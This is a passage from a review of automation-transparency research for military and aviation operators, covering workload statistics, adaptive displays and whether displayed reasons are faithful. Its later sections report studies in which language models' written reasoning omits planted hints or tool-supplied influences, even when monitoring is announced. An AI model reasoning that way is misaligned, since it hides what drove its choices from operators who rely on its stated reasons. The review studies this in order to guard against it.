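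Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis, also from 2023, combined ten studies and did not find enough evidence to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not directly contradict Sargent and co-workers, because transparency may still help.

### How both verdicts could be right

Part of the difference may arise because Rajabiyazdi asked whether transparency helps across all studies comparable to the ten, which is harder to answer than whether it helped in those ten.

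Suppose ten experiments find an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations. Each result has a standard error of 0.3, and the true effect also varies from one experiment to another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the ten experiments alone, only the first source of uncertainty matters:

standard error of the average = √(0.3² ÷ 10) ≈ 0.09

The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about 0.11 to 0.49, so transparency helped on average. To generalise to similar experiments, the analyst has to include the variation between them:

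standard error of the average = √((0.3² + 0.5²) ÷ 10) ≈ 0.18

The interval now runs from about −0.06 to 0.66, which includes zero. The same ten results support both "it helped" and "we cannot say that it helps". With 30 such experiments, this interval would be about 0.09 to 0.51, which excludes zero, so we could say that it helps.

The analysts may also have defined transparency differently. Sargent and co-workers included explanations of how a system works, raw data, and the automation's confidence in its advice. The Western Australian researchers treat confidence separately, and found that showing it did not improve accuracy overall. An average across all of these depends heavily on how many studies of each kind an analyst includes.

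The choice of outcome can matter just as much. In the soldier-team experiment, an analyst would record a benefit by choosing fuel use but no difference by choosing battery use. In the 2024 experiment with confidence labels, the fuller display raised hits by six percentage points among students who saw no labels, but raised correct rejections by only one. A meta-analysis of hits would therefore show a benefit from that display, while one of correct rejections would show almost none.

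Published studies may also overstate the benefits, because journals prefer significant results and small experiments reach significance only when they happen to find a large effect. Sargent and co-workers' estimate for errors is large enough to suggest that it may be overstated. Control station designers can probably learn more from the variation between studies than from either average, since a display that helps with one task may not help with another.

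### Pooling one group's experiments

The Western Australian group avoided much of this problem by combining its own experiments, which all used much the same vehicle task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that the combined results show higher accuracy, faster decisions, lower workload and more trust with the fuller display. The display therefore saved effort, which is a better result than merely adding none.

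The individual experiments were less consistent:

| Experiment | Decision time with the fuller display | Workload with the fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 13.5 seconds, down from 18.0 | 53.0 out of 100, down from 57.6 |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 2024 | Shorter | Lower |
| *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, 2025 | Shorter | Lower |
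| Loft and colleagues | Shorter | No difference |
| Tatasciore and co-workers, 2023, with a second task | No difference | No difference |

Where workload fell, the drop was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations in the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues and 0.2 or less in the 2024 experiment. Decision time fell more noticeably, by a quarter for Gegoff and colleagues' participants.

In the first of two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 students decided no faster with the fuller display, even though they had nothing else to do. They had six seconds before each decision to study the conditions on the map, so they may already have done some of the work the display would have spared them. The experiment also mixed the two displays at random within a session, which may have kept students from developing a routine for reading the fuller one.

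Faster decisions are good only if people still check the advice. The Western Australian researchers usually time only correct decisions, and most of those are acceptances of correct advice. Among students without confidence labels in the 2024 experiment, acceptances made up about four in five correct decisions with the fuller display. Average decision time could therefore fall even if catching a wrong plan took as long as before. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, people with the more transparent display also checked the advice less often, which would save time whether or not checking less was a good idea.

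The pooled result also comes from one laboratory, and from a task in which the basic display leaves students with a lot of arithmetic. It is good evidence that a display can save work by showing completed calculations, but much weaker evidence about the workload of a squad leader who reads "possible ambush at the bridge", because that leader has no calculation to do.

### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

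Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether a fuller display reduces the harm from time pressure. Participants in the vehicle task had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the agent's advice. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The fuller display improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

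In a hypothetical example, accuracy with 25 seconds to decide is 80 per cent on the basic display and 86 per cent on the fuller one. With 12 seconds, it is 72 and 78 per cent. The fuller display raises accuracy by six points at both time limits, and the shorter limit lowers it by eight points on both displays. A crew short of time should still have the fuller display, but having it does not justify halving their decision time.

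The 12-second limit was a constraint. Students in the 2024 experiment had up to 25 seconds and averaged about 11 seconds on correct decisions, so many of their decisions must have taken longer than 12 seconds. A 25-second limit would have cut off few of them.

Perhaps the fuller display did help most under time pressure, since it does some of the participants' work for them, but they then had no time left to check the agent's figures against the map. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process the extra information. Recording eye movements would help to show whether people skip this information or read it but don't check the figures.

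### Why unchanged workload ratings do not rule out a cost

Many of the reassuring workload results are findings of "no significant difference", which can mean either that there was no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. In the squad-robot study by Boyce and colleagues, workload averaged 38 out of 100 with the simplest display and 41 with the fullest, with 15 students in each group. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 15, as in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly −8 to +14, so the fullest display might have made the job a little easier or considerably harder.

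Researchers would need about 140 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point rise. If each person used both displays and their two ratings had a correlation of 0.7, a little over 40 people would be enough. Even with that correlation, the experiment with 34 navigators could easily have missed a five-point rise.

Counting nonsignificant results across studies makes the problem worse. If 17 experiments like the one by Boyce and colleagues each found a nonsignificant three-point rise in workload, a reviewer who counted verdicts would report 17 studies with no increase, even though combining their figures would show a significant one (p ≈ .02).

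Researchers can test directly for the absence of a meaningful increase in workload by deciding beforehand how large an increase is acceptable, perhaps five points, and checking whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. The Boyce result would fail this test. Gegoff and colleagues' result would pass, because their interval runs from a fall of about nine points to a fall of less than one. Their study of 193 participants is therefore better evidence against an increase in workload than several small studies that found no difference.

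Besides sample size, the lack of time pressure is a problem, because a harder display may slow participants down without making them feel busier. In the convoy experiments, the simulation paused until the participant had chosen a route. The students in Stowers and colleagues' follow-up took longer with +U, but their workload did not rise significantly. On a moving vehicle, the operator would have to take those extra seconds from other tasks. Participants can also keep their workload steady by ignoring the new panel, so an unchanged rating may only mean that they didn't use it.

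Participants with only one decision to make can also read a few more lines of text and still rate the work as easy. A second task would make it easier to detect how much attention the extra text takes up. Participants in the convoy and squad-robot studies had to look for targets as well, but students in most of the Western Australian experiments had only the vehicle decision to make.

The 2023 experiment by Tatasciore and co-workers was the exception. Students who had another task to do by hand were still more accurate with the fuller display, but they decided no faster and reported no less workload. The display also did not make up for the accuracy they lost because of the second task. The faster decisions and lower workload in the group's pooled results may therefore depend partly on students having nothing else to do.

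## Showing less, and displays that adjust

An operator who is already handling several tasks may do better with fewer panels. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory and recommended hiding the automation's reasons by default during operations. Designers may give this recommendation a lot of weight because the participants were qualified Army aviators rather than students. However, the paper's published averages contradict two of its main conclusions.

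### Four tasks at once

The 24 aviators averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, they did four tasks at once: pressing a button when a light came on, retuning a radio when they heard their callsign, keeping a drifting circle inside a square, and pumping fuel between tanks. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes the software and notes that non-pilots can easily learn these tasks.

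An automated assistant could take over any of the four tasks. It estimated the aviator's workload from a model that scored each of 192 task combinations. If the estimate rose above an upper limit, the assistant picked the task whose removal should help most, and if the estimate fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to hand back.

With voluntary handover, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to switch. With forced handover, the assistant made the change itself and the aviator could not reverse it.

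The opaque display showed only the switches. The transparent display added a panel with a graph of estimated workload, the limits that triggered a handover, and controls for adjusting how the assistant made decisions. The panel therefore gave a reason for each handover (Level 2), but the reason was always how busy the aviator was. It gave no reasons, such as a road closure or a fog report, that an operator could check against outside information.

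Each aviator spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations of display and handover. The simulation sometimes froze so that the researchers could ask the aviator about the situation.

### Conclusions that don't match the averages

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent panel raised workload (p = .002), that the opaque display gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005), and that transparency did not significantly increase trust (p = .098). Each p-value comes from a test that combined several measures. Such a test can detect a difference between two displays, but determining which display did better requires looking at the individual measures.

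| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating afterwards (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
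| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The aviators did not report a significantly higher workload with the transparent panel, and their pupil and heartbeat measures did not differ significantly either. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to lights differed significantly between displays, and both were better with the transparent panel.

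The researchers put a minus sign in front of these two scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. (The table above removes the minus sign.) They seem to have forgotten this reversal when interpreting the results, because they describe the panel as making both scores worse.

Projection was also much better with the transparent panel, at 0.63 compared with 0.29 (p < .001). A second analysis by the same researchers supports these averages. It placed the opaque display higher on a combined scale where better projection lowered a person's position. In their conclusion, the researchers credit first transparency and then opacity with supporting projection.

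The comprehension result matches the averages, although most of the difference came from forced handovers. One comprehension question was about which tasks the assistant had recently taken over. Aviators who had flipped the switches themselves would probably remember regardless of what was on the screen, while the others might have missed a handover while looking at the panel.

The eye-tracking data also suggest that the panel drew attention away from the tasks. With the panel open, aviators looked back less often at the drifting circle (p = .009) and the fuel tanks (p = .025). Their scores on those two tasks did not differ significantly between displays.

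The type of handover affected the combined trust measure (p = .002), but ratings on the trust questionnaire hardly changed. The only individual measure that differed significantly was the share of viewing time aviators spent on the fuel task while the assistant was running it, about 26 per cent with forced handover and 13 per cent with voluntary (p = .049). Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as distrust, but it could also be sensible for aviators who might get the task back without warning.

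### Whether to hide reasons by default

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays and voluntary handover during demanding phases of flight. They recommend keeping transparency for training, rehearsal and when the crew asks for it. Their advice about handover is better supported than their advice about displays. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handover and 0.64 with forced handover.

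The case for opaque displays would be weak even if the panel had raised workload, because the study could measure how much attention the panel took but not whether it helped aviators refuse a bad suggestion. Nobody classified the assistant's suggestions as correct or incorrect, so the study has no hits or correct rejections. The researchers set the assistant to score about 80 per cent on most tasks, but that figure describes how well it did a task after taking over, not how often it was right to suggest a handover.

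If the operator guarding the base could not see the road closure, a study like this one would measure the reduction in time spent looking at the display but not the vehicle's late arrival.

The experiment also compared a large panel with no panel. A few words beside the switch, such as "workload high", would have given the main reason and taken much less attention. Because the panel combined a graph, limits and controls, the experiment cannot show which of them drew the aviators' eyes. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the two extremes, with a small sample and a simplified task. The automation was also simulated.

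Most reviews have found no rise in workload from transparency, and according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the meta-analysis by Sargent and co-workers also found that it made people moderately faster. The aviator study is a good reason to check where a busy crew looks before adding a permanent panel, but not to remove the agent's reasons from the screen.

### Information on request

Designers can keep the default display small by letting operators call up specific information when they need it. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) tested this with support from Australia's defence research organisation. Some participants in an unmanned-vehicle task requested information as they needed it, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order.

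According to *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants who could choose whether to see the extra information asked for it on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster than the other group and trusted the agent more, with similar accuracy. The time saving is unsurprising, because the other group had to go through every item, even those they didn't need. A tougher test would compare information on request with a full display that people can take in at a glance or ignore.

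### Letting the operator choose the level

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports two experiments that made this comparison. Students chose between a basic display and a fuller one for each mission, rather than requesting single items. They did the Western Australian vehicle task with an agent that was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers expected people who had chosen the fuller display themselves to read it more carefully and so catch more wrong advice.

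In the first experiment, 73 students completed 50 missions with each fixed display and 50 in which they could choose the display. When they had a choice, they previewed the mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then picked a display. They picked the fuller one on 39 per cent of these missions. Twelve students never picked it and four always did.

When students had a choice of display, they accepted 91 per cent of the correct advice, compared with 88 per cent with the fixed basic display and 92 per cent with the fixed fuller one. They did not reject significantly more wrong advice than with either fixed display, and were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They also reported a higher workload in missions where they had to choose.

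The fuller display had not improved sensitivity in that experiment even when it was always on, so the option to choose it could hardly have helped. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, closer to their earlier studies, with 88 students. They removed the preview and gave each type of display its own block of missions. In the block with a choice, the basic display appeared first, and students could press a button at any time to add the rest of the information.

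They did so on 43 per cent of missions. Again, they were no more accurate with the choice than with either fixed display. They trusted the agent more with the choice than with the fixed basic display (p = .03), but workload did not differ significantly this time. In the final block, students with the fixed fuller display were better at telling right advice from wrong than those with the fixed basic one (p = .03). Students with the choice did not differ significantly from either group.

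One weakness of this approach is that people have to decide whether they need the information before seeing it. In the first experiment, students rated missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty when they chose the fuller display and 3.9 when they didn't. But a mission can look easy when the agent is wrong. If travel time counts for 80 per cent of the decision and the agent has left out a thunderstorm, a student may see a simple comparison and no reason to press the button.

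Higher stakes also made no significant difference to how often students chose the fuller display. They chose it on 40 per cent of missions with a larger financial penalty for mistakes and 37 per cent of the others.

Students in the experiments also had little to gain from a smaller display, because they had no second task and the fuller display appeared without delay or much clutter. The researchers had considered adding such drawbacks, but left them out because students in a pilot study were already reluctant to choose the fuller display. An aviator with four tasks would free up more attention by hiding a panel, but would also have less time to notice that it was needed.

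### Software that chooses the level

The third option is for software to estimate what the operator needs and adjust the display. In a report for a US Air Force laboratory, Bennett (1997) described a "dynamically adaptive interface" that changes its displays or controls in response to measurements of the user. Kumar Akash and co-workers at Purdue University developed a full method in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*.

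Their participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, 15 per mission, and tried to finish as fast as possible. Before each building, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and was right 70 per cent of the time. The low-transparency display showed the robot's finding and its recommendation. The medium one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the high one also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

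The software has to work from behaviour, because it can't stop to give people a questionnaire before every building. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of things is hidden. The model has these parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The robot's recommendation, whether its last one was right, and the transparency level |
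| Observations | Whether the person agrees, and how long the response takes |
| Reward | Minus the seconds lost through the armour decision and the response time |

The software controls only the transparency level. To estimate how people move between states, Akash and colleagues used data from 196 online participants who had completed a mission at each fixed level. The software then repeats three steps for every building.

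The system estimates a person's trust and workload, starting with a probability for each state. In the fitted model, a person with high trust agrees with the robot about 98 per cent of the time, and a person with low trust disagrees more than 99 per cent of the time. A response faster than about 1.2 seconds makes low workload more likely.

The software chooses the transparency level with the highest expected reward. To calculate this for each level, it multiplies the expected reward in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. The expected reward includes later buildings, each counting for about 94 per cent as much as the one before.

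As a made-up example, suppose a person with high trust would lose 100 seconds over the rest of the mission with the high level and 110 with the low level. A person with low trust would lose 120 seconds with the high level and 105 with the low level. If the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that the person has high trust, the expected loss is 102 seconds for the high level and 109.5 for the low level, so it shows the thermal images.

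**Observe and update.** The person agrees or disagrees, and the software revises its estimate. Suppose it had expected high trust with a probability of 0.87, and the person disagrees:

probability of high trust = (0.87 × 0.021) ÷ (0.87 × 0.021 + 0.13 × 0.997) ≈ 0.12

One disagreement is enough to reverse the estimate. The software then allows for the chance that trust will change again before the next building. With the numbers in the example above, it would switch to the low level.

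### What the reward favours

The reward for the armour decision comes from the time each choice costs:

| | Light armour | Heavy armour |
|---|---|---|
| No gunmen | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Gunmen | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

When the robot recommends light armour, following its advice takes an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, while heavy armour always takes seven. Someone with no other information should ignore this advice unless it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. High trust wastes time here, and the software can try to reduce trust by showing more information.

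The total reward combines this with response time:

total = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

The weight ζ (zeta) sets how much the armour decision matters relative to a fast response. Akash and colleagues tried three values. At 0.50, a second lost to a bad decision counts the same as a second spent thinking, and the software never showed the thermal images. At 0.91 and 0.95, a second lost to a bad decision counts about 10 and 19 times as much, and the software showed the images when it was nearly certain that trust was high.

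### What the adaptive display achieved

Akash and colleagues tested the three settings in two further online experiments, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions. Participants made the best decisions with the fixed high level, but responded slowly. They responded faster with the fixed low and medium levels, but made worse decisions. All three adaptive settings fell between the fixed low and high levels on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, participants made better decisions than with the fixed medium level, but took longer.

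So the method lets a designer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, which is useful. But the published comparison was only with fixed levels, so it does not show that the software picked the right moments to show more. Displaying the thermal images for randomly chosen buildings might also give results between those of the low and high levels. A fair test would compare random display with the software's choices, showing the images equally often in each, to see whether the software's timing led to better decisions.

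The model also leaves out the main reason for showing the images, which is to help people tell good advice from bad. In its reward formula, the chance that people agree with the robot depends on their trust but not on whether the robot is right, so more information can only change how often they agree. In signal detection theory's terms, the formula includes bias but not sensitivity. Real participants could look for gunmen in the images, so the software probably undervalued the images.

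The software also treats a careful rejection of a bad plan as low trust, and a slow response as high workload, although the person may just be studying the images. It could then remove information the person was using.

Akash and colleagues point out two other limitations. They assumed that trust and workload do not affect each other, and they fitted the model to data from people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission. The adaptive version sometimes changed the display from one building to the next, which could itself affect trust and workload.

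### Newer designs

Later designs use more information about the situation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes a display for people who supervise autonomous ships from shore. It would adjust the detail, timing and form of explanations to the level of risk and the operator's state. Its inputs would include sensor confidence, nearby traffic, visibility, the operator's reaction times and how often the operator has intervened. Using risk as well as behaviour should help, because the display then need not shorten an explanation when the operator responds slowly and a collision is possible. The framework is a proposal, not evidence that such a display improves decisions.

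*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which the assistant may only support the controller, under fixed rules about what it can take on. Its screen shows what the automation is doing, what it proposes and who is responsible for each task, with short reasons. The researchers held workshops with expert controllers to find out which tasks the assistant could take over, when it should do so, how far ahead it should announce a change and how selective its explanations should be. Workshops like these can show what controllers would accept, but an experiment is needed to test whether controllers catch more of the assistant's mistakes.

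A display that automatically hides information can also mislead its user. Suppose the resupply robot's screen normally warns when a threat report is old. If the software hides that warning because the squad leader seems busy, the leader may assume the report is recent. The display could avoid this by leaving a small marker wherever it hides something, and by never hiding a warning that could change the leader's decision.

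## Where the displayed reasons come from

A display can mislead an operator by hiding a reason or by showing one that had nothing to do with the agent's choice. Suppose the screen at the base shows "short road closed" as the reason for the long route, but the planning software chose that route only because vehicles in its training examples usually took it. An operator who knows the road is open reports this and asks for a new plan. The agent recommends the long route again, and the operator cannot find out why.

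Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it is the one that produced the choice, whether or not it is true. If an agent avoids a short road because an outdated map wrongly marks it as closed, the displayed reason "short road closed" is false but faithful, and it shows the operator where the plan went wrong. If the road really is closed but the closure played no part in the agent's choice, the same reason is true but unfaithful. If a patrol then confirms the closure, the plan will look sound even though it may be bad.

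Most transparency experiments could not test this, because researchers scripted the agent's reasons and made them accurate. Even the miscalculated figures in the University of Western Australia's vehicle task were faithful, because the recommendation was based on them. A working agent has to generate its own reasons, and whether they are faithful depends on how it makes decisions.

### Planners that can report a constraint

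A planner with explicit rules and goals is the easiest case. It lists the possible routes, strikes out those that break a rule and picks the best of the rest. If it logs each rule it applies, the display can show which rule eliminated the short road.

Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, propose Goal Terrain, a display of this kind for Army teams. Designers would encode the team's goals, constraints, resources and expectations, and the display would highlight departures from them. In their example, scouts must clear a suspicious package from a road before a convoy arrives. Their only drone can watch for enemy fighters or look for a remote detonator, but not both. If the scouts find several packages, the system would show how this affects the plan and suggest alternatives, such as slowing or diverting the convoy. The proposal includes a rough drawing but no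 test with operators.

A logged rule may be only part of the reason. If the short road is closed and its bridge is also too weak for the vehicle, a display with room for one reason might show only the closure. An operator who reports the road open would be puzzled when the route stayed the same. The planner could prevent this by replanning as if the road were open and showing both rules if the route did not change.

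### Turning probabilities into sentences

Robots with unreliable sensors often plan with probabilities, and many use a partially observable Markov decision process. Akash and colleagues used this kind of model to adjust displays, but here it chooses the robot's actions. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) used templates to turn the parts of such a model into sentences. Their simulated robot scouts buildings for a human teammate, who can put on protective gear before going in.

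| Part of the model | What the robot's message can convey |
|---|---|
| Action | The doctor's office is safe |
| Belief about the hidden state | 67 per cent confidence in that assessment |
| Likely outcomes | A 33 per cent chance of injury without protective gear |
| Observations | The sensors have found traces of dangerous chemicals |
| Sensor accuracy | The camera software misses gunmen 30 per cent of the time |
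| Rewards | Going in without gear is dangerous, and gear costs a little time |

A made-up example shows where the confidence figure comes from. Gunmen occupy one building in five. According to the robot's model, its camera misses them 30 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Its microphone picks up suspicious talk 80 per cent of the time when gunmen are present and 10 per cent of the time when they are not. If the camera finds nobody but the microphone picks up suspicious talk:

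chance of gunmen = (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.375

The robot would report 62.5 per cent confidence that the building is safe. With no suspicious talk, it would report about 98 per cent.

These figures are faithful because the robot also uses them to choose its action, but they are only as accurate as its model. In the example, if the camera has broken and misses everyone, the true chance of gunmen is 67 per cent, but the robot will still report 37.5 per cent.

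The templates describe one decision at a time, but operators often want to know why the agent rejected the plan they expected. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) addresses that question for the same type of planner by comparing alternative courses of action.

### The reconnaissance-robot experiments

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested two of these explanations on 140 people recruited online. Each completed three missions of eight buildings with one version of the robot. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal and forced the team to start again, but putting the gear on and taking it off each took 30 seconds. One version was always right. Another had a faulty camera and called some dangerous buildings safe, so about one recommendation in six was wrong.

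The robot gave its verdict alone, or with either its confidence or the readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. The table shows the results for the faulty robot. The last two rows are calculated from the two above them and are approximate, partly because participants who restarted a mission saw some buildings again.

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
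| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Successful missions | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Hits | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 43% | 72% | 67% |

Both explanations significantly improved trust, mission success and decisions, but did not significantly change the share of recommendations that people followed. With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures.

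Faithful explanations did not always improve decisions much. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), describes an earlier version that reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. With the faulty robot, participants made 74 per cent of decisions correctly, hardly better than with the verdict alone. When the camera was broken, a report that it had found nobody was useless. The microphone helped because its readings could contradict the camera's.

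The researchers added the two successful explanations in a second round, after the two-sensor version failed. The people who saw only the verdict seem to have taken part earlier, which makes the comparison less reliable, although the differences are large.

A follow-up study supports the result for confidence. In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) had 61 students at a US military college each complete eight missions with a robot that was right about 12 buildings in 15. When the robot included its confidence with its recommendations, correct decisions rose from 69 to 85 per cent, and the share of recommendations that students followed fell from 89 to 79 per cent. Those averages imply that students accepted nearly all the wrong advice without the confidence figure and about a third of it with the figure.

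The students also felt they understood the robot better when it gave its confidence, but they correctly identified which parts needed repair only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when they saw only the verdict (p = .001). Wang and colleagues suggest that students without the confidence figure had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Showing the figure can therefore improve a crew's decisions while leaving them less able to repair the robot.

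### Learned models

A neural network that has learned to choose routes combines its inputs through a very large number of numerical weights, none of which is labeled "road closure", so it has no list of rules to display. Engineers can train a simpler model to imitate the network and display that model's reasons instead. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) studied explanations for a robot that learns from rewards. The explanations were based on decision trees, which reach a choice through a series of simple questions.

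The tree may not imitate the network faithfully. If it picks the same route in 95 cases out of 100, the other five may be the unusual missions in which the operator most needs an explanation. Even when the two agree, the tree's choice may depend on a different factor.

A language model can write its own explanation. Many models produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text reads like a planner's log, but it is not guaranteed to include what determined the answer.

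Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes taking questions that a model answers correctly, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keeping the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those cases where the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. For a planning agent, the hint might be a note that the commander likes the coast road. If the agent then switches to the coast road and its reasoning mentions only fuel and distance, the operator can't see that the note influenced the choice.

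*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Earlier work that Young cites put the rate at 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

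In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An interface that showed operators only the answer and its short justification would leave out most of these acknowledgments.

Planning agents would receive much of their information from databases, messages and sensors, which may make the reasoning they display less complete. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) placed identical text about a user's preferences either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool. All 15 models were less likely to state that they were tailoring the answer when the text came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. The questions concerned matters such as politics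 and ethics, so the size of the gap may differ for route planning.

Even a complete chain of reasoning may not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted small models from each step of a mathematics solution and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, two sentences about looking for an error seemed equally important, but one had no effect on the chance of reaching that answer, while the other raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that read the solutions could only partly identify the important steps. Software that shortens an agent's reasoning to fit a screen could also misidentify them.

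### How people respond to written explanations

The Army Research Laboratory has tested language-model explanations on people, though not explanations of military plans. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to judge whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

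Explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = .44). Participants followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = .03). In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones, the same agreement bias that some vehicle experiments found. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed decisions without improving them.

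In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose science and mathematics problems that their 125 participants would struggle to check. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
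| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only weakly. Full reasoning left the acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and the one-sided argument raised it by four points. Even the seven-point drop from showing both sides could be chance, because each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers and there were no significance tests.

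The helpfulness ratings are more worrying for display designers. In 83 per cent of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. A different model wrote the one-sided argument after the AI had answered, so the argument could not have described how the AI reached its answer.

Other experiments had better results. On law-school admission questions, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 72.5 per cent accuracy with language-model explanations and 48.5 per cent with the prediction alone, although participants still corrected fewer than half of the wrong predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, in a fact-checking study, explanations did not increase over-reliance and users often used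 the evidence to identify misleading explanations. In both tasks, people could check an explanation against other material, as Mercado and colleagues' participants could with their messages.

### Planning assistants built on language models

A planning assistant could use a language model to write the plan, the reasons and the confidence figure. Its screen might look just like a SAT display, with a route at Level 1, a paragraph of reasons at Level 2 and a predicted arrival time at Level 3. The operator could not tell from the screen whether the reasons came from a planner's log or from a model that had learned what such reasons usually sound like.

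Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept a recommendation without giving the real reason for it. They suggest combining language models with explicit records of beliefs, goals and commitments. At the base, a language model could turn a patrol's radio message into the entry "short road open", and a conventional planner could then choose the route and log its reason. The language model could put that reason into a sentence. The operator would still need to see the original message, because the language model might have misread it.

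The laboratory's experiment with income and course results is a poor substitute for testing such an assistant with operators. A plan has many parts, so an operator may accept the route and reject the timing, and a crew may know things that the assistant does not. A useful test would give trained operators both right and wrong plans, with some reasons that were true but had not affected the plan.

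### Checks a designer can run

Designers can test faithfulness before any operator sees the display. *Position* (2026) describes changing a factor cited as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. For the base agent, this means marking the short road as open and rerunning the plan. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so each version needs many runs. If the agent picks the long road in 46 of 50 runs with the short road closed and 45 of 50 with it open, the closure hardly mattered, whereas a drop to eight of 50 with it open would mean the closure mattered a great deal.

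An unchanged route doesn't prove that the reason was false, because a weak bridge could also rule out the short road. The designer has to remove both obstacles to find out. The designer can also change factors the agent did not mention, such as the commander's preference for the coast road, which is the only way to reveal a cause that the display leaves out.

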